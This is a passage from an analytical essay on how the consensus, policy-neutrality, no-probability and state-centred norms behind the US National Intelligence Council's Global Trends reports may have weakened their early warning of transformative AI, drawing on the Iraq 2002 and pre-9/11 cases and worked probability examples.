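# Institutional constraints on long-range technology foresight in the US intelligence community

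## The reports, the rules behind them, and what early warning means

Global Trends was a series of public reports in which the US National Intelligence Council (NIC) described how the world might look 15 to 20 years ahead. Seven editions appeared between 1997 and 2021. The NIC is a small group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, the official who coordinates the 18 organisations of the US intelligence community. The NIC's Strategic Futures Group was responsible for the series until August 2025, when the Director's office announced that it would abolish the group.

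The writers followed four norms from intelligence analysis more generally. They sought wording that contributors could agree on, left American politics and policy alone, attached no probabilities to their scenarios (descriptions of possible futures, offered to widen thinking), and treated states as the main actors in world affairs. These norms may have made the reports weak as early warning of transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. How much they weakened the reports depends partly on what a report must contain to count as a warning, and partly on how binding each norm was, since an editor can drop a norm that is only a habit but not one required by law.

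### Who writes the assessments, and for whom

*The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (2011), a Congressional Research Service briefing paper for members of Congress, traces the council's history to the scholars who wrote reports for the Office of Strategic Services, the US intelligence agency during the Second World War. Their work and some of the scholars eventually moved to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), where an Office of National Estimates opened in 1950. Its board of experts pooled the judgement of every agency to spare the President another failure like the one before Pearl Harbor. The board published more than 1,500 estimates in 23 years. In one from September 1962, it judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place offensive missiles in Cuba, but photographs showed the missile bases there a month later.

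William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, abolished the board in 1973. He complained of its "ivory-tower mentality" and replaced it with specialists called National Intelligence Officers, who each covered a region or subject. Stansfield Turner, a later director, formed these officers into the NIC in 1979. Congress later wrote the NIC into law, and in 2004 moved it to the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). By 2011 the NIC had about 14 officers. Eight covered regions or countries, and six covered subjects, including science and technology.

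Under the U.S. Code section *National Intelligence Council*, the Director appoints the NIC's members from the agencies and from outside government, and they serve at the Director's pleasure. Congress named one kind of document they must write, the National Intelligence Estimate, which must include agencies' alternative views. Its readers are the President, heads of departments, senior military commanders and Congress, the same people the Director must supply with intelligence under the Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*. The NIC section does not mention Global Trends, so a Director could start, change or end the series without asking Congress.

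Intelligence Community Directive 207, ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* (2008), sets out the NIC's other duties. It made the NIC responsible for strategic warning and for a Long-Range Analysis Unit that was to study "under-examined strategic threats". It also let National Intelligence Officers send senior policymakers personal assessments that the other agencies had not cleared, as long as the officers explained where they departed from the community's view. On paper, an officer who expected a large technological change could tell the White House without anyone's agreement.

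### How an Estimate differs from Global Trends

A National Intelligence Estimate is the intelligence community's formal judgement on a question of national security. *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how one is produced. Officials circulate terms of reference, which define the issues and assign the drafting, and one or more analysts write a draft. Representatives of the agencies then meet to review the text line by line. The heads of the agencies and the Director of National Intelligence consider the result. An agency that still disagrees can put its own view in the text or a footnote. The finished Estimate counts as the Director's official position and goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. The process can take a long time, although the National Intelligence Council produced its 2002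 Estimate on Iraqi weapons in about four weeks, under intense pressure, and got significant parts of it wrong.

Estimates are normally secret, though ODNI has occasionally released a summary, as it did in December 2007 with the main judgements on Iran's nuclear programme. They have no fixed horizon. They usually deal with the foreseeable future, but the Congressional Research Service mentioned China's likely evolution over 20 years as a possible subject. It doubted that an Estimate on such a broad question would be more accurate or perceptive than the work of leading academics. It considered Estimates most valuable when the agencies have information that outside experts lack.

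That doubt is a reason to handle 20-year questions more openly, as Global Trends did. The foreword to the 2021 edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* describes its purpose as giving policymakers a framework early in each administration, while officials are drawing up a national security strategy. The reports were intended first for the incoming or re-elected President, according to the Pardee Center's *U.S. National Intelligence Council's quadrennial Global Trends reports*; the centre's forecasters contributed to four editions. But the NIC also published the reports and sought contributors well beyond the government. According to *Paradox of Progress* (Null, 2017), the team behind the 2017 edition interviewed 2,500 people from 35 countries over about two years.

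Officers of the CIA, the State Department, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies also contributed to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, according to its acknowledgements. Some joined workshops, some reviewed drafts and some wrote passages. Several dozen scholars and the foresight offices of foreign governments contributed as well.

Such review is different from coordination, in which agencies agree on a draft's wording or register dissent. The National Intelligence Council wrote in the 2021 foreword to Global Trends that the report gave the NIC's own perspective and was not "the official, coordinated view of the US Intelligence Community". The Congressional Research Service had likewise called the 2008 edition an assessment and "not an NIE". John McLaughlin, who had been in charge of Estimates as deputy head of the CIA, told the staff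 of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters down their judgements. That familiar complaint does not automatically apply to Global Trends, which did not have to go through the same negotiation. If the NIC softened its judgements, it did so by choice or under informal pressure from the many reviewers.

### How binding each norm is

Rules about intelligence writing differ in who can change them. Only Congress can change a statute. A Director's signature is enough to amend or withdraw a written directive. No single person or agency controls an unwritten convention, but agencies expect one another to keep it, and an official who breaks it is likely to meet resistance. A habit is the way a team has come to write, and the editor of the next edition can drop it.

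The main written rule for analysts is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It rests on a 2004 law, now the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, in which Congress told the Director to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and independent of political considerations. Zulauf, who had served as the community's analytic ombuds (the official who hears complaints about bias), thought the law's wording was probably too thin to guide analysts from day to day, which is why ODNI spelled the standards out (*Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*).

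Directive 203 contains five standards. Analysts must be objective, keep their work free of political considerations, deliver it in time, use all available sources, and follow nine rules of tradecraft. The tradecraft rules deal with:

- describing the quality of sources
- explaining uncertainty, with a fixed scale of terms for likelihood
- separating evidence from assumptions and judgements
- considering alternatives
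- relevance to the reader
- clear argument
- explaining changes from earlier judgements
- accuracy
- visual presentation

The directive covers every analytic product, but ODNI asks a product to meet each standard only "in a manner appropriate to its purpose", which gives speculative reports some leeway. The National Intelligence Council used this leeway for Global Trends, which it described as necessarily more speculative than most intelligence assessments. It said the report still followed the fundamentals of tradecraft by grounding arguments in data, stating caveats, considering alternative hypotheses and avoiding advocacy.

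According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the community's public website, ODNI established the standards in 2007 and revised them in January 2015, and the Director approved them again in June 2023. The amendments since 2015 concern the ombuds and annual training for analysts. There is no sign of a change in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 203 in April 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' independent list of the same name showed no replacement in July. But the Federation's list also omits the earlier amendments, so it is weak evidence that no small changes were made.

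The four norms have very unequal support. The norm about American politics and policy has two rows in the table because it combines a legal rule with an unwritten one.

| Norm | Rank in an Estimate | Rank in Global Trends |
|---|---|---|
| Seek agreement | Statute and directive, with dissent allowed | Habit |
| Do not advocate a policy or serve a party | Statute and directive | Statute and directive |
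| Do not analyse American plans and conduct | Convention | Convention |
| Give scenarios no probabilities | No written basis | Habit |
| Treat states as the main actors | Habit | Habit |

The law does not require unanimity, even for Estimates. Congress defined the NIC's formal products as the judgement of the intelligence community as a whole, but in the same section it told the NIC to include the views of agencies that disagree. Global Trends did not go through coordination, and no statute or directive explains a preference for inoffensive wording in it.

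Congress requires intelligence analysis to be independent of political considerations, and ODNI forbids analysts to shape an assessment to suit "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". Neither rule prevents an analyst from describing what the United States, or an American company, is likely to do. Analysts' broader silence on American affairs is a matter of custom. According to the Congressional Research Service, detailed treatment of US plans has "traditionally" been outside the work of intelligence agencies. The 2021 edition departs from this custom in one of its five scenarios, in which the United States leads a revival of democracy, helped by partnerships between its government and its companies.

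The practice of leaving probabilities off scenarios has the weakest claim to be a rule, because in Directive 203 ODNI tells analysts to explain how likely an event is and to address likelihood, among other things, when they discuss alternative futures. A defender could cite the clause about purpose and argue that a scenario is not a forecast. That is a reasonable defence, but leaving the probabilities off is still the authors' choice.

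Neither directive contains an instruction to put states at the centre, and the reports do so unevenly. The 2021 report examined individuals and societies, states, and the international system as separate levels. Null found the 2017 edition full of influential individuals and groups outside government. If there is a norm of focusing on states, it is a matter of emphasis.

A rule's formal rank is an imperfect guide to practice. Even an informal habit can last through several editors if none of them questions it. Federal law still provides for a National Intelligence Council (NIC), but in July 2026 The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* described a "wholesale hollowing out" of the council, reporting that about 20 people had left or lost their posts and that its top official was on administrative leave. A month earlier, Reuters' *U.S. intelligence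 employees brace for cuts under new director* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the CIA no longer contributed to some NIC assessments.

### What counts as strategic warning

Strategic warning is notice of a major danger or change, given early enough for policymakers to adjust policy. An alert that an attack will begin tomorrow does not qualify, because it leaves no time to change a budget, a law or an alliance. Directive 207, which gave the National Intelligence Council the duty of strategic warning, was still on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's list of directives in April 2026, but a separate 2006 directive on the warning system was not.

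A report gives strategic warning of a development if it meets five conditions:

1. It names the development, precisely enough for a reader to recognise it.
2. It states how likely the development is.
3. It gives a time range, or signs by which a reader could tell that the development was approaching.
4. It appears early enough for a government to act.
5. It reaches someone who is able to act.

ODNI already asks its analysts for nearly all of what these conditions require. In Directive 203, it tells them to address "the likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome, to identify indicators that would change their judgement where appropriate, and to deliver their work while the reader can still use it. The conditions do not cover accuracy, so a report can satisfy all five and still be wrong. In the 1962 estimate on Cuba, analysts took up the right question in time but judged the danger unlikely.

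The NIC never offered Global Trends as a warning about anything in particular. Its stated goal was to help readers prepare for a range of futures, and it expressly declined to make a specific prediction of the world in 2040. An edition that fails the test therefore doesn't fall short of that goal. But a President who relied on the series to learn what was coming would still have needed the missing parts. The NIC also had a duty to warn, whichever of its products was meant to fulfill it.

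Pandemic disease is a convenient test because the National Intelligence Council (NIC) has judged its own record on it. *Global Trends 2040* says that earlier editions identified the potential for new diseases and even included pandemic scenarios, but that the NIC "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive a pandemic could be. The earlier editions therefore partly meet the first condition, since they named the event but not its size. They also meet the fourth and fifth, because the 2017 edition came out three years before COVID-19 spread and the NIC wrote the series for incoming Presidents.

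The record looks thin on likelihood and timing. Calling something a "potential" doesn't give its probability, and the scenarios in Global Trends didn't include probabilities either. Null's summary of the 2017 edition mentions pandemics briefly, as a problem that countries will have to cooperate to avoid, and gives no date or signs to watch for. The 2017 edition could have included an estimate, because pandemics have happened often enough for an analyst to work out a rough rate and state the chance of one within 20 years. An official deciding how many masks to stockpile would find that number more useful than a story about 2040.

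### Why transformative AI is a hard case

The definition of transformative AI covers only its effects on society, not what the machines can do or how they work. To meet the first condition, an author would therefore have to describe change on the scale of the industrial revolution and give AI as the cause. Listing AI among the important technologies of the coming decades, or expecting it to raise productivity and displace some workers, is not enough.

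Likelihood is harder to estimate here than with disease because there are no past cases to count. The closest comparison is the industrial revolution, a single episode that took generations. This lack of precedent is a problem for the National Intelligence Council's approach. It chose demographics, the environment, economics and technology as the foundations of its 2021 report partly because existing data let it make projections about them with reasonable confidence. Such data are a good guide to how populations will age, but they are much less useful for predicting a break in the trend. A forecaster can still estimate a probability by asking experts or extrapolating from computing power and test results, but that estimate will be easier to attack than one based on a count of past pandemics.

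Private firms build the technology, and most of the leading ones are American. The agencies' usual advantage over outsiders is access to secrets about foreign governments, which is of little help in judging what a company in California will have working in five years. The convention against analysing American plans and conduct also applies here, as it would not if the leading developers were foreign defence ministries.

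The NIC published an edition about every four years, and the 2021 edition rested on three years of research. A technology that went from laboratory demonstration to general use in less than four years could therefore arrive between editions. Whether transformative AI would come that quickly is disputed. A long horizon should help in either case, because authors who look 20 years ahead can describe a fast change well before it starts, if they take that possibility seriously.

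Jay Clayton became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August 2026 (Guldogan, 2026, *Jay Clayton sworn in as 9th US director of national intelligence*). Two months later he also took charge of AI policy at the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. A warning about AI from the NIC would now go straight to an official with the power to respond, but it would concern a policy he runs himself.

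## Writing by consensus

Consensus drafting means writing a text that includes only what most of its contributors and reviewers accept. Views that lose the argument are left out, and a reader can't tell that anyone held them. Coordination also involves circulating drafts and collecting objections, but an agency that is overruled can record its dissent, so a reader of the Estimate learns that somebody disagreed and why.

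An editor who averages asks each contributor for a number, and even the most extreme number moves the result a little. In wide consultation, the writers listen to people's opinions and then decide which to use, rather than combining them. The team behind the 2017 edition of Global Trends was free to ignore any of the people it interviewed.

### How far reviewers shaped Global Trends

Global Trends is hard to use as evidence that consensus limits foresight, because the National Intelligence Council (NIC) published it without coordination. Any power reviewers had over it was informal, and the best evidence of that power is what the people involved have said.

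In *Change and Continuity*, a memoir of his time as NIC chairman from 2009 to 2014, Kojm (2015) argued that only intense engagement with outside experts could produce such a report, since no secret source can reveal the world 15 years ahead. Mathew Burrows, the principal drafter of the 2012 edition, described that engagement at a panel transcribed in the Atlantic Council's *Global Trends 2030*. The council, a Washington think tank, helped the NIC take its ideas to audiences abroad.

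Those audiences objected to several of the futures Burrows showed them. Many Americans and Europeans wanted a bleaker version of the scenario in which globalisation stalls. His team considered a repeat of the 1920s and 1930s, decided the world had become too interconnected for one, and kept its own version. Some listeners found the most cooperative scenario too optimistic, but the team kept that as well. A hopeful scenario for the Middle East won little support, but Burrows told the panel he would stand by it. Frederick Kempe, the think tank's president, nevertheless said that outside experts were "in many respects shaping the final outcome". Both accounts can be true if experts influenced the topics and emphasis while the drafters made the final decisions.

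This is only one drafter's account, given while he was presenting the report to the public. He described disagreements mostly about how gloomy to be, and he didn't say what colleagues inside government had struck out. But bold language about technology was evidently acceptable. Burrows said his team had seen technology as a weakness of earlier editions and had held meetings in Silicon Valley. He described 3D printing and robotics as part of "a third industrial revolution" in manufacturing.

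Pressure from inside the agencies is harder to see. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, draws on a review of strategic surprises since the start of the Second World War. It lists pressure for group consensus and for "clean story lines" among the barriers to early warning, because both limit discussion of unlikely outcomes. It also describes a reluctance to warn, which it attributes to fear of crying wolf, being wrong, upsetting the group's consensus or annoying superiors. An analyst who feels that reluctance may leave an odd idea out of the first draft, so reviewers never see it. The training aid covers intelligence analysis in general, but CIA officers contributed to Global Trends and may have brought the same habits to it.

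On this evidence, reviewers of Global Trends had influence but no veto.

### The argument in steps

The case that consensus drafting weakens early warning of an unprecedented technology has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A passage survives review only if most reviewers accept it.
2. Before such a technology arrives, few reviewers expect it within the period that the report covers.
3. Drafters therefore soften or drop passages that forecast it.

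Burrows's account weakens the first premise, since he kept scenarios that many of his listeners disliked. The premise is more plausible as a tendency, because authors must work harder to defend passages that fewer people accept, and most will do so for only a few passages.

The second premise is plausible for most technologies. Even a technology that already exists elsewhere can arrive earlier than experts estimate. The CIA counted the 1949 Soviet atomic test among its examples of intelligence failure because it came five years earlier than the agency's weapons analysts had thought possible. Experts have disagreed widely about when transformative AI will arrive, so the number of reviewers who expected it would have depended on whom the NIC asked.

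The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because a reviewer who thinks a development improbable can still accept a sentence that calls it possible. The argument works only if reviewers cut what they personally don't believe, so that the report never names the development, or if they insist on wording so mild that the report names it without conveying its likelihood and no longer warns anyone.

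### Two worked examples

Suppose ten drafters consider whether some event will happen within 20 years. Nine put the chance at 2% and one puts it at 50%. The mean estimate is 6.8% and the median is 2%. If a passage needs majority approval, and drafters approve only what they expect to happen, the text won't mention the event.

These results can lead to different decisions. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance exceeds 5%, an official who sees the mean will take it and one who sees the median won't. An official who reads the agreed text won't know they have this decision to make.

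The mean isn't necessarily the right answer. A common alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds, which reduces the outlier's influence here and yields about 2.9%. Which figure is better depends on whether the tenth drafter knows something the others don't. A reader who saw all ten numbers could at least ask whether that is the case.

In the second example everyone agrees, and the text still understates the danger. Five analysts each begin with even odds that an event will happen. Each then studies a different piece of evidence and arrives at 70%. In odds, each has moved from 1:1 to 7:3, so each piece of evidence is 7/3 times as probable if the event is coming as it is if the event is not. To combine the evidence, multiply the five ratios:

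(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69.2

Odds of 69.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 98.6%. But when the analysts compare conclusions, they find that they all estimated 70%, and they agree on the word "likely". On the intelligence community's scale, "likely" covers 55 to 80%, while 98.6% would be "almost certain". Averaging the five estimates would not have helped, since the average is also 70%.

The calculation assumes that if an analyst already knew whether the event would happen, seeing one piece of evidence would not help to predict the others. Real evidence rarely meets this standard. If all five analysts had read the same defector's report, they would have one piece of evidence between them, and the correct estimate would be 70%. With two independent pieces, it would be about 84%. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much the sources overlap, which the analysts can't find out by comparing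 conclusions.

### Iraq in 2002

The October 2002 Estimate on Iraqi weapons is the best-documented example of agencies agreeing on something false. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter in the report of the commission that investigated the failure, the agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could assemble a nuclear device by the end of the decade. Frontline's *The October '02 National Intelligence Estimate* traces how the Estimate's key findings, later proven wrong, reached the President's State of the Union speech and Colin Powell's presentation to the United Nations.

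The State Department's intelligence bureau had disagreed about the nuclear programme. It was not persuaded that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium, and thought they were much more likely meant for artillery rockets. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Key Judgments* (2002), the first paragraph refers readers to the bureau's alternative view directly after the claim that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

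Readers of the public version had no such pointer. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a foreign-policy research institute, compared the two texts and found that the public one left out the dissents of the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department. The public text also presented judgements as facts. For example, it dropped the words "We judge" from the sentence "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological weapons] agents". The White House released excerpts of the secret text in July 2003, four months after the invasion. The Parliament of Australia later reprinted them and highlighted the words that the public had not seen in 2002.

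The Iraq case suggests that a dissent is most at risk when officials prepare a text for the public, and Global Trends was public from the start. In the Iraq case the agencies overstated the threat and the sceptics were the minority, so it does not show that consensus makes a text timid. Consensus moves a text toward what most contributors already believe, which in 2002 was that Iraq had the weapons. With an unprecedented technology, the majority is more likely to expect nothing unusual, so consensus would suppress a warning, although it would suppress doubts if most contributors became alarmed.

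Haste is another explanation for the error. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the Estimate in September 2002, during the debate about going to war. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later inquiry, the agencies had never written an Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and their last thorough joint assessment was almost two years old. Global Trends had no comparable deadline, so any lesson from Iraq about rushed agreement applies to it only weakly.

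The failure changed how the NIC worked. Robert Hutchings, then its chairman, required the other National Intelligence Officers to review the outline and draft of every Estimate. Kojm, one of his successors, carried the 2004 law's passage on analytic differences in his pocket at meetings of the National Intelligence Board, where the agencies consider an Estimate before the Director approves it. He wrote that he tried to settle disagreements beforehand but did not water judgements down, and that he included important differences in the key judgements. Twice he cancelled a meeting because the agencies were too far apart. Kojm is describing his own fairness, but his account does show that by 2009 the formal procedure protected minority views more explicitly than Global Trends, where the editors could drop a view without telling the reader.

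### Terrorism before September 2001

The NIC published Global Trends 2015, the second edition in the series, in December 2000, nine months before al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. Gannon (2001), then the NIC's chairman, said in a speech that the council had worked on the report for about 18 months with government specialists and a wide range of outside experts.

*Global Trends 2015* did consider terrorism. The passages reprinted in the CIA's *"Global Trends 2015" Terrorism-Related Excerpts* describe badly governed states with weak economies and porous borders as "prime breeding grounds" for it. According to Defense One's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* (2014), the report expected terrorists based in the Middle East to strike American diplomatic and military facilities, as they had in Kenya, Tanzania and Yemen. *Retour sur le document de prospective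 américain Global Trends 2015* (François and Leprince, 2017), a French military study, adds that the report expected terrorists to make more use of international computing, finance and transport networks, but concludes that it underestimated the threat.

The edition thus described terrorism as a growing problem but did not predict the attacks of September 2001, which, as Defense One noted, changed the course of American foreign policy for the next decade. *The CIA's Foggy Crystal Ball* (Harper's, 2009) dismissed the edition as an exercise in "group think". But showing that consensus was to blame would require evidence that a contributor pressed for a stronger warning and lost the argument, and none of these accounts mentions such a contributor. A simpler explanation is that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks, and almost any analyst who extrapolated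 from that record would have expected more bombings of embassies and ships.

The 2000 edition may also have had a more formal status than its successors. Harper's reported that the National Intelligence Board released it, whereas the NIC issued the 2021 edition as its own view. If the board did approve the text, the edition is weaker evidence about informal consensus and stronger evidence about official review.

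### What review is good for

Lone forecasters are often wrong, so reviewers have reason to distrust them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts over 20 years. According to The Washington Times (2012), the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation, and their accuracy fell when they looked more than a year ahead. When they claimed to be 80 or 90% confident, they were often right only 60 or 70% of the time.

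These findings concern individuals, so they don't show that a group would have done better by talking. They do weaken the case that the drafter at 50% in the first example deserved more weight than the nine at 2%. They also suggest discounting the analysts' estimates in the second example. If each analyst's 70% should be 60%, the five independent pieces of evidence support about 88%, which is well below 98.6% but still higher than "likely" conveys.

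Review can also let specialists add what regional experts have underplayed. Kojm recalled that an officer on loan from the National Center for Medical Intelligence made sure HIV featured prominently in drafts about Africa, and that the economics officer brought in investors' views on Russia and Egypt. A reviewer who understood AI could have done the same for Global Trends, if colleagues had treated the reviewer's point as expertise rather than eccentric opinion.

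Reviewers are much less likely to catch an error that they all share. In *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, a study of the 2008 edition, Wirtz and George identified several analytical biases that had shaped that edition despite the NIC's consultations. Officials also take a joint assessment more seriously than one analyst's memo, whether or not it is correct. That would be an advantage if the agencies agreed on a true warning, but it also helped the errors of the 2002 Estimate reach the United Nations the following year.

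### Dissents, minority chapters and other remedies

The obvious remedy is to let contributors to a public report sign dissents, as agencies can in an Estimate. This would work best where a minority disputes something the majority has written, as when the State Department's bureau disagreed with a sentence about nuclear weapons. Someone who expects transformative AI may find hardly any text on the subject to dissent from. Agencies sign the dissents in Estimates, but a minority scattered across several agencies and universities might not control any of them, so the NIC would have to let individuals sign, including outsiders.

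A separately written chapter avoids both difficulties. The NIC could ask people who hold a minority view to write it before the main draft is finished, and let reviewers correct its facts but not veto its conclusion. Annexes to Estimates are a near precedent. Kojm limited Estimates to 20 pages plus three of key judgements, but he encouraged annexes of one or two pages on single topics, and a typical Estimate had six to ten of them. He observed that the key judgements are the only part that all senior policymakers are likely to read. A minority chapter would therefore need a sentence in the opening summary, or the President might not learn of it.

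Choosing which minority views to include is harder. Over a 20-year horizon, there are dozens of developments that at least one competent person thinks have a substantial chance of happening, and a report with a chapter on each would contain too many warnings to be useful. A reasonable rule would admit a development only if its effect would be very large and its proponents would state a probability and name signs that readers could use to judge whether they were right, a requirement many enthusiasts would fail to meet.

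The 2012 edition had a lighter version of this, a box of "black swans", or improbable events with great consequences. Burrows said that most of them were harmful and that rapid climate change was the one his team understood least. A box like this lets a report include a subject that reviewers would never accept as a forecast, but it contains no argument and no named person vouches for it.

A CIA training aid recommended a "premortem", in which analysts assume that their conclusion has turned out wrong and work out why. This makes disagreement part of the assignment, so a junior analyst can voice a doubt without seeming disloyal. The training aid also recommended seeking opinions from outside the mainstream on slow, sweeping changes such as technological revolutions. Neither practice requires a change in the law, and a premortem takes little more than an afternoon. However, an editor can still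 leave the ideas it produces out of the draft.

A minority chapter would not help the five analysts at 70%, because none of them dissents. Their editor should instead ask each analyst to list the evidence behind the number before they meet, then check which sources overlap before settling on a word for the likelihood.

All these remedies also depend on who takes part. The National Intelligence Council's *GT 2040 Acknowledgements* lists fourteen organisations that contributed research and commissioned work to the 2021 edition, including the Brookings Institution, the RAND Corporation, Oxford Economics and the National Science Foundation. None was an AI developer. Some of their staff may have expected transformative AI within 20 years, but if nobody the NIC consulted did, a dissent or a separate chapter would have had no minority view to preserve.

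## Leaving the United States out of the analysis

A minority chapter on transformative AI would have to describe American companies, and it would be hard to write without some view of what American politicians will let them do. Four rules restrict intelligence analysts' work on domestic matters, but only an unwritten convention is much of an obstacle to a report like Global Trends.

### Four rules about domestic matters

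One of the four is the legal definition of foreign intelligence. The *National Security Act of 1947*, as amended, defines it as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and persons, or about international terrorism. A study of an American company's research plans does not meet that definition, though a study of a foreign government's attempt to steal them does. The Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis*, a chapter of its 1975 report on the CIA's activities inside the United States, explains that Congress wanted an effective central agency for foreign intelligence and gave the CIA broad powers, but that everything the agency does has to relate to foreign intelligence in some way.

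The definition restricts the NIC less than it might seem to, because Congress defined "national intelligence" separately and more broadly. That term covers information from inside or outside the country if it concerns more than one agency and involves a threat to the United States, weapons of mass destruction, or "any other matter bearing on United States national or homeland security". An American AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon would seem to qualify. A cautious lawyer could reply that the broader definition still applies only to "intelligence", which Congress said "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence (work against foreign spies), without saying whether it includes anything else. The wording is debatable, but it does not forbid anyone to write about the United States.

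In 1947 Congress denied the CIA police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers, as well as "internal security functions", because it did not want to create a secret police force. The intelligence community's web page *Central Intelligence Agency* still lists these restrictions. The CIA nevertheless opened Americans' mail and, in Operation CHAOS, kept files on opponents of the Vietnam War, as the Rockefeller Commission reported. Congress now also prohibits agencies from collecting information about Americans because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and worship. President Reagan set most of the detailed limits on collection in Executive Order 12333 (1981). They apply to American companies as well as individuals, but the order lets agencies collect publicly available information under procedures that the Attorney General approves.

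The 2004 law and ODNI's Directive 203 bar analysts from recommending policy. An analyst may write that a foreign government would probably fall if American troops left, but not that the troops should stay. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania describes the analyst's task as showing reality as it is, not as a politician or an agency would like it to be. An analyst who wants a particular policy may select evidence that favours it, and readers who suspect this will discount the evidence.

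By convention, analysts also avoid assessing American politics or the effects of American policy, even when they recommend nothing. An analyst would hesitate to write that a troop withdrawal is likely because the President needs votes in Ohio, or that keeping the troops in place has failed. The President's opponents could use either statement, and an analyst who instead found that the policy was working would look like a flatterer. Agencies also have to serve the next President, which gives them good reason to avoid the subject. A more practical reason is that a President usually knows the administration's plans better than the analysts do.

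The table applies the four rules to a passage in Global Trends about an American AI company, written from public information.

| Rule | Source | Purpose | Effect on the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of foreign intelligence | National Security Act | Direct the agencies' work abroad | Open to argument |
| Limits on collection | National Security Act, Executive Order 12333 | Prevent domestic spying | Procedures for handling the information |
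| Ban on recommending policy | 2004 law, Directive 203 | Prevent biased analysis | No advice on what to do about the company |
| Convention on US politics and policy | Custom | Stay out of party politics | No prediction of how Congress or the President will treat the company |

An author who followed all four rules could still describe the company's products, estimate how quickly they will improve and explain how they might affect employment or the balance of power between countries.

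### Fuerth's blind spots

In a *World Future Review* article on the 2030 edition, Leon Fuerth, a senior national security official in the Clinton administration, discussed the drawbacks of keeping a distance from policy. He distinguished limitations that the NIC's managers had chosen from those that came with belonging to the intelligence community, and he put this distance among the latter. He accepted the reasons for it, which are to protect the analysts' reputation for objectivity and to discourage policymakers from shopping around for intelligence that supports what they already want to do. But he argued that it also gives analysts blind spots where domestic and foreign policy affect each other. He called these blind spots "macular", after the central part of the retina, where damage hides whatever a person is looking at directly.

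Suppose Congress subsidises computer-chip factories. A foreign government responds by subsidising its own, prices fall, and American manufacturers ask Congress for more help. An analyst who describes only the foreign government's decisions will report the spending without its cause, and will probably be surprised by the next round. Any assessment of China's AI strategy has the same problem if it leaves out the American decisions to which China is responding.

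Fuerth's argument is about the structure of government, and he did not name a forecast in the 2030 edition that had gone wrong because of a blind spot. He thought the larger failure was not the NIC's but that of policymakers, who had no systematic way to use foresight in making long-range policy. He also opposed making the NIC the gatekeeper for such work, since intelligence agencies can be conservative about what counts as a security problem and had taken a long time to accept climate change as one.

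Fuerth's remedy was to combine the NIC's work with other sources at a higher level. *The United States' difficulty in accepting multipolarity*, a brief from the European Union's foreign-policy research institute (EUISS), describes his 2012 plan. A unit in the National Security Council would gather intelligence and outside work on long-range developments at home and abroad, and study why earlier policies had failed. The President would set aside regular time for long-range planning. Fuerth reportedly tried and failed to persuade the Obama administration to adopt the plan.

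The law already provides a place for such a unit. In the 1947 Act, Congress gave the National Security Council the job of advising the President on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. Congress therefore never expected the intelligence agencies to do that job, and the omission of American policy from Global Trends would matter little if the council's staff had added it afterwards. Fuerth complained that nobody in government did this systematically. A President who received Global Trends got the foreign analysis and had to work out the rest.

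Wirtz and George approached the reports' weaknesses differently, by reviewing the forecasts in the 2025 edition 14 years after its publication. They wanted to know what makes such estimates accurate, what causes mistakes and why analysts miss some important developments. George had spent 30 years as a CIA analyst and had served as a National Intelligence Officer. They found biases in that edition, and also found that American long-range estimates in general give too little consideration to one critical factor. The Academy of Political Science's summary of their study does not list the biases or identify the factor, so we cannot assume that the factor is the United States. The summary does support the more general point that some of the faults persist when the writing team changes.

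### Writing about American decline

Despite the convention, Global Trends did not leave the United States out entirely. Its principal author for the 2020, 2025 and 2030 editions, who also wrote the EUISS brief, recalled that from 2004 the series openly described the United States and the West as in relative decline. He mentioned a story in the 2020 edition about the domestic breakdown of Pax Americana, the international order that American power maintains.

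The Obama administration tried to avoid a public discussion of American decline, and much of the foreign-policy elite was not ready to accept the idea. The NIC published it anyway, in more than one edition and under presidents of both parties. In 2004 the European Commission also objected to the 2020 edition's portrayal of a faltering Europe, although most of the European experts the NIC had consulted agreed with it.

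The 2030 edition made the United States one of its main uncertainties. It included the country's role among six "game-changers", the factors the NIC thought would decide which future came about, and asked whether Americans would be able to work with new partners to remake the international system. The question is partly about domestic politics, because a country's willingness to lead depends on its voters. By 2021 the NIC was apparently being more discreet. Joshua Huminski, who reviewed that year's edition for Diplomatic Courier, detected an "undercurrent" about Washington's declining influence that was perhaps not stated explicitly. He also considered the lack of suggestions the report's greatest strength.

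These editions disprove the simple version of the claim, that the NIC could not write about the United States at all. They are weaker evidence about the convention, because an author can describe relative decline without judging any American decision. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 2% a year while the rest of the world grows by 4%. After 20 years its share will be:

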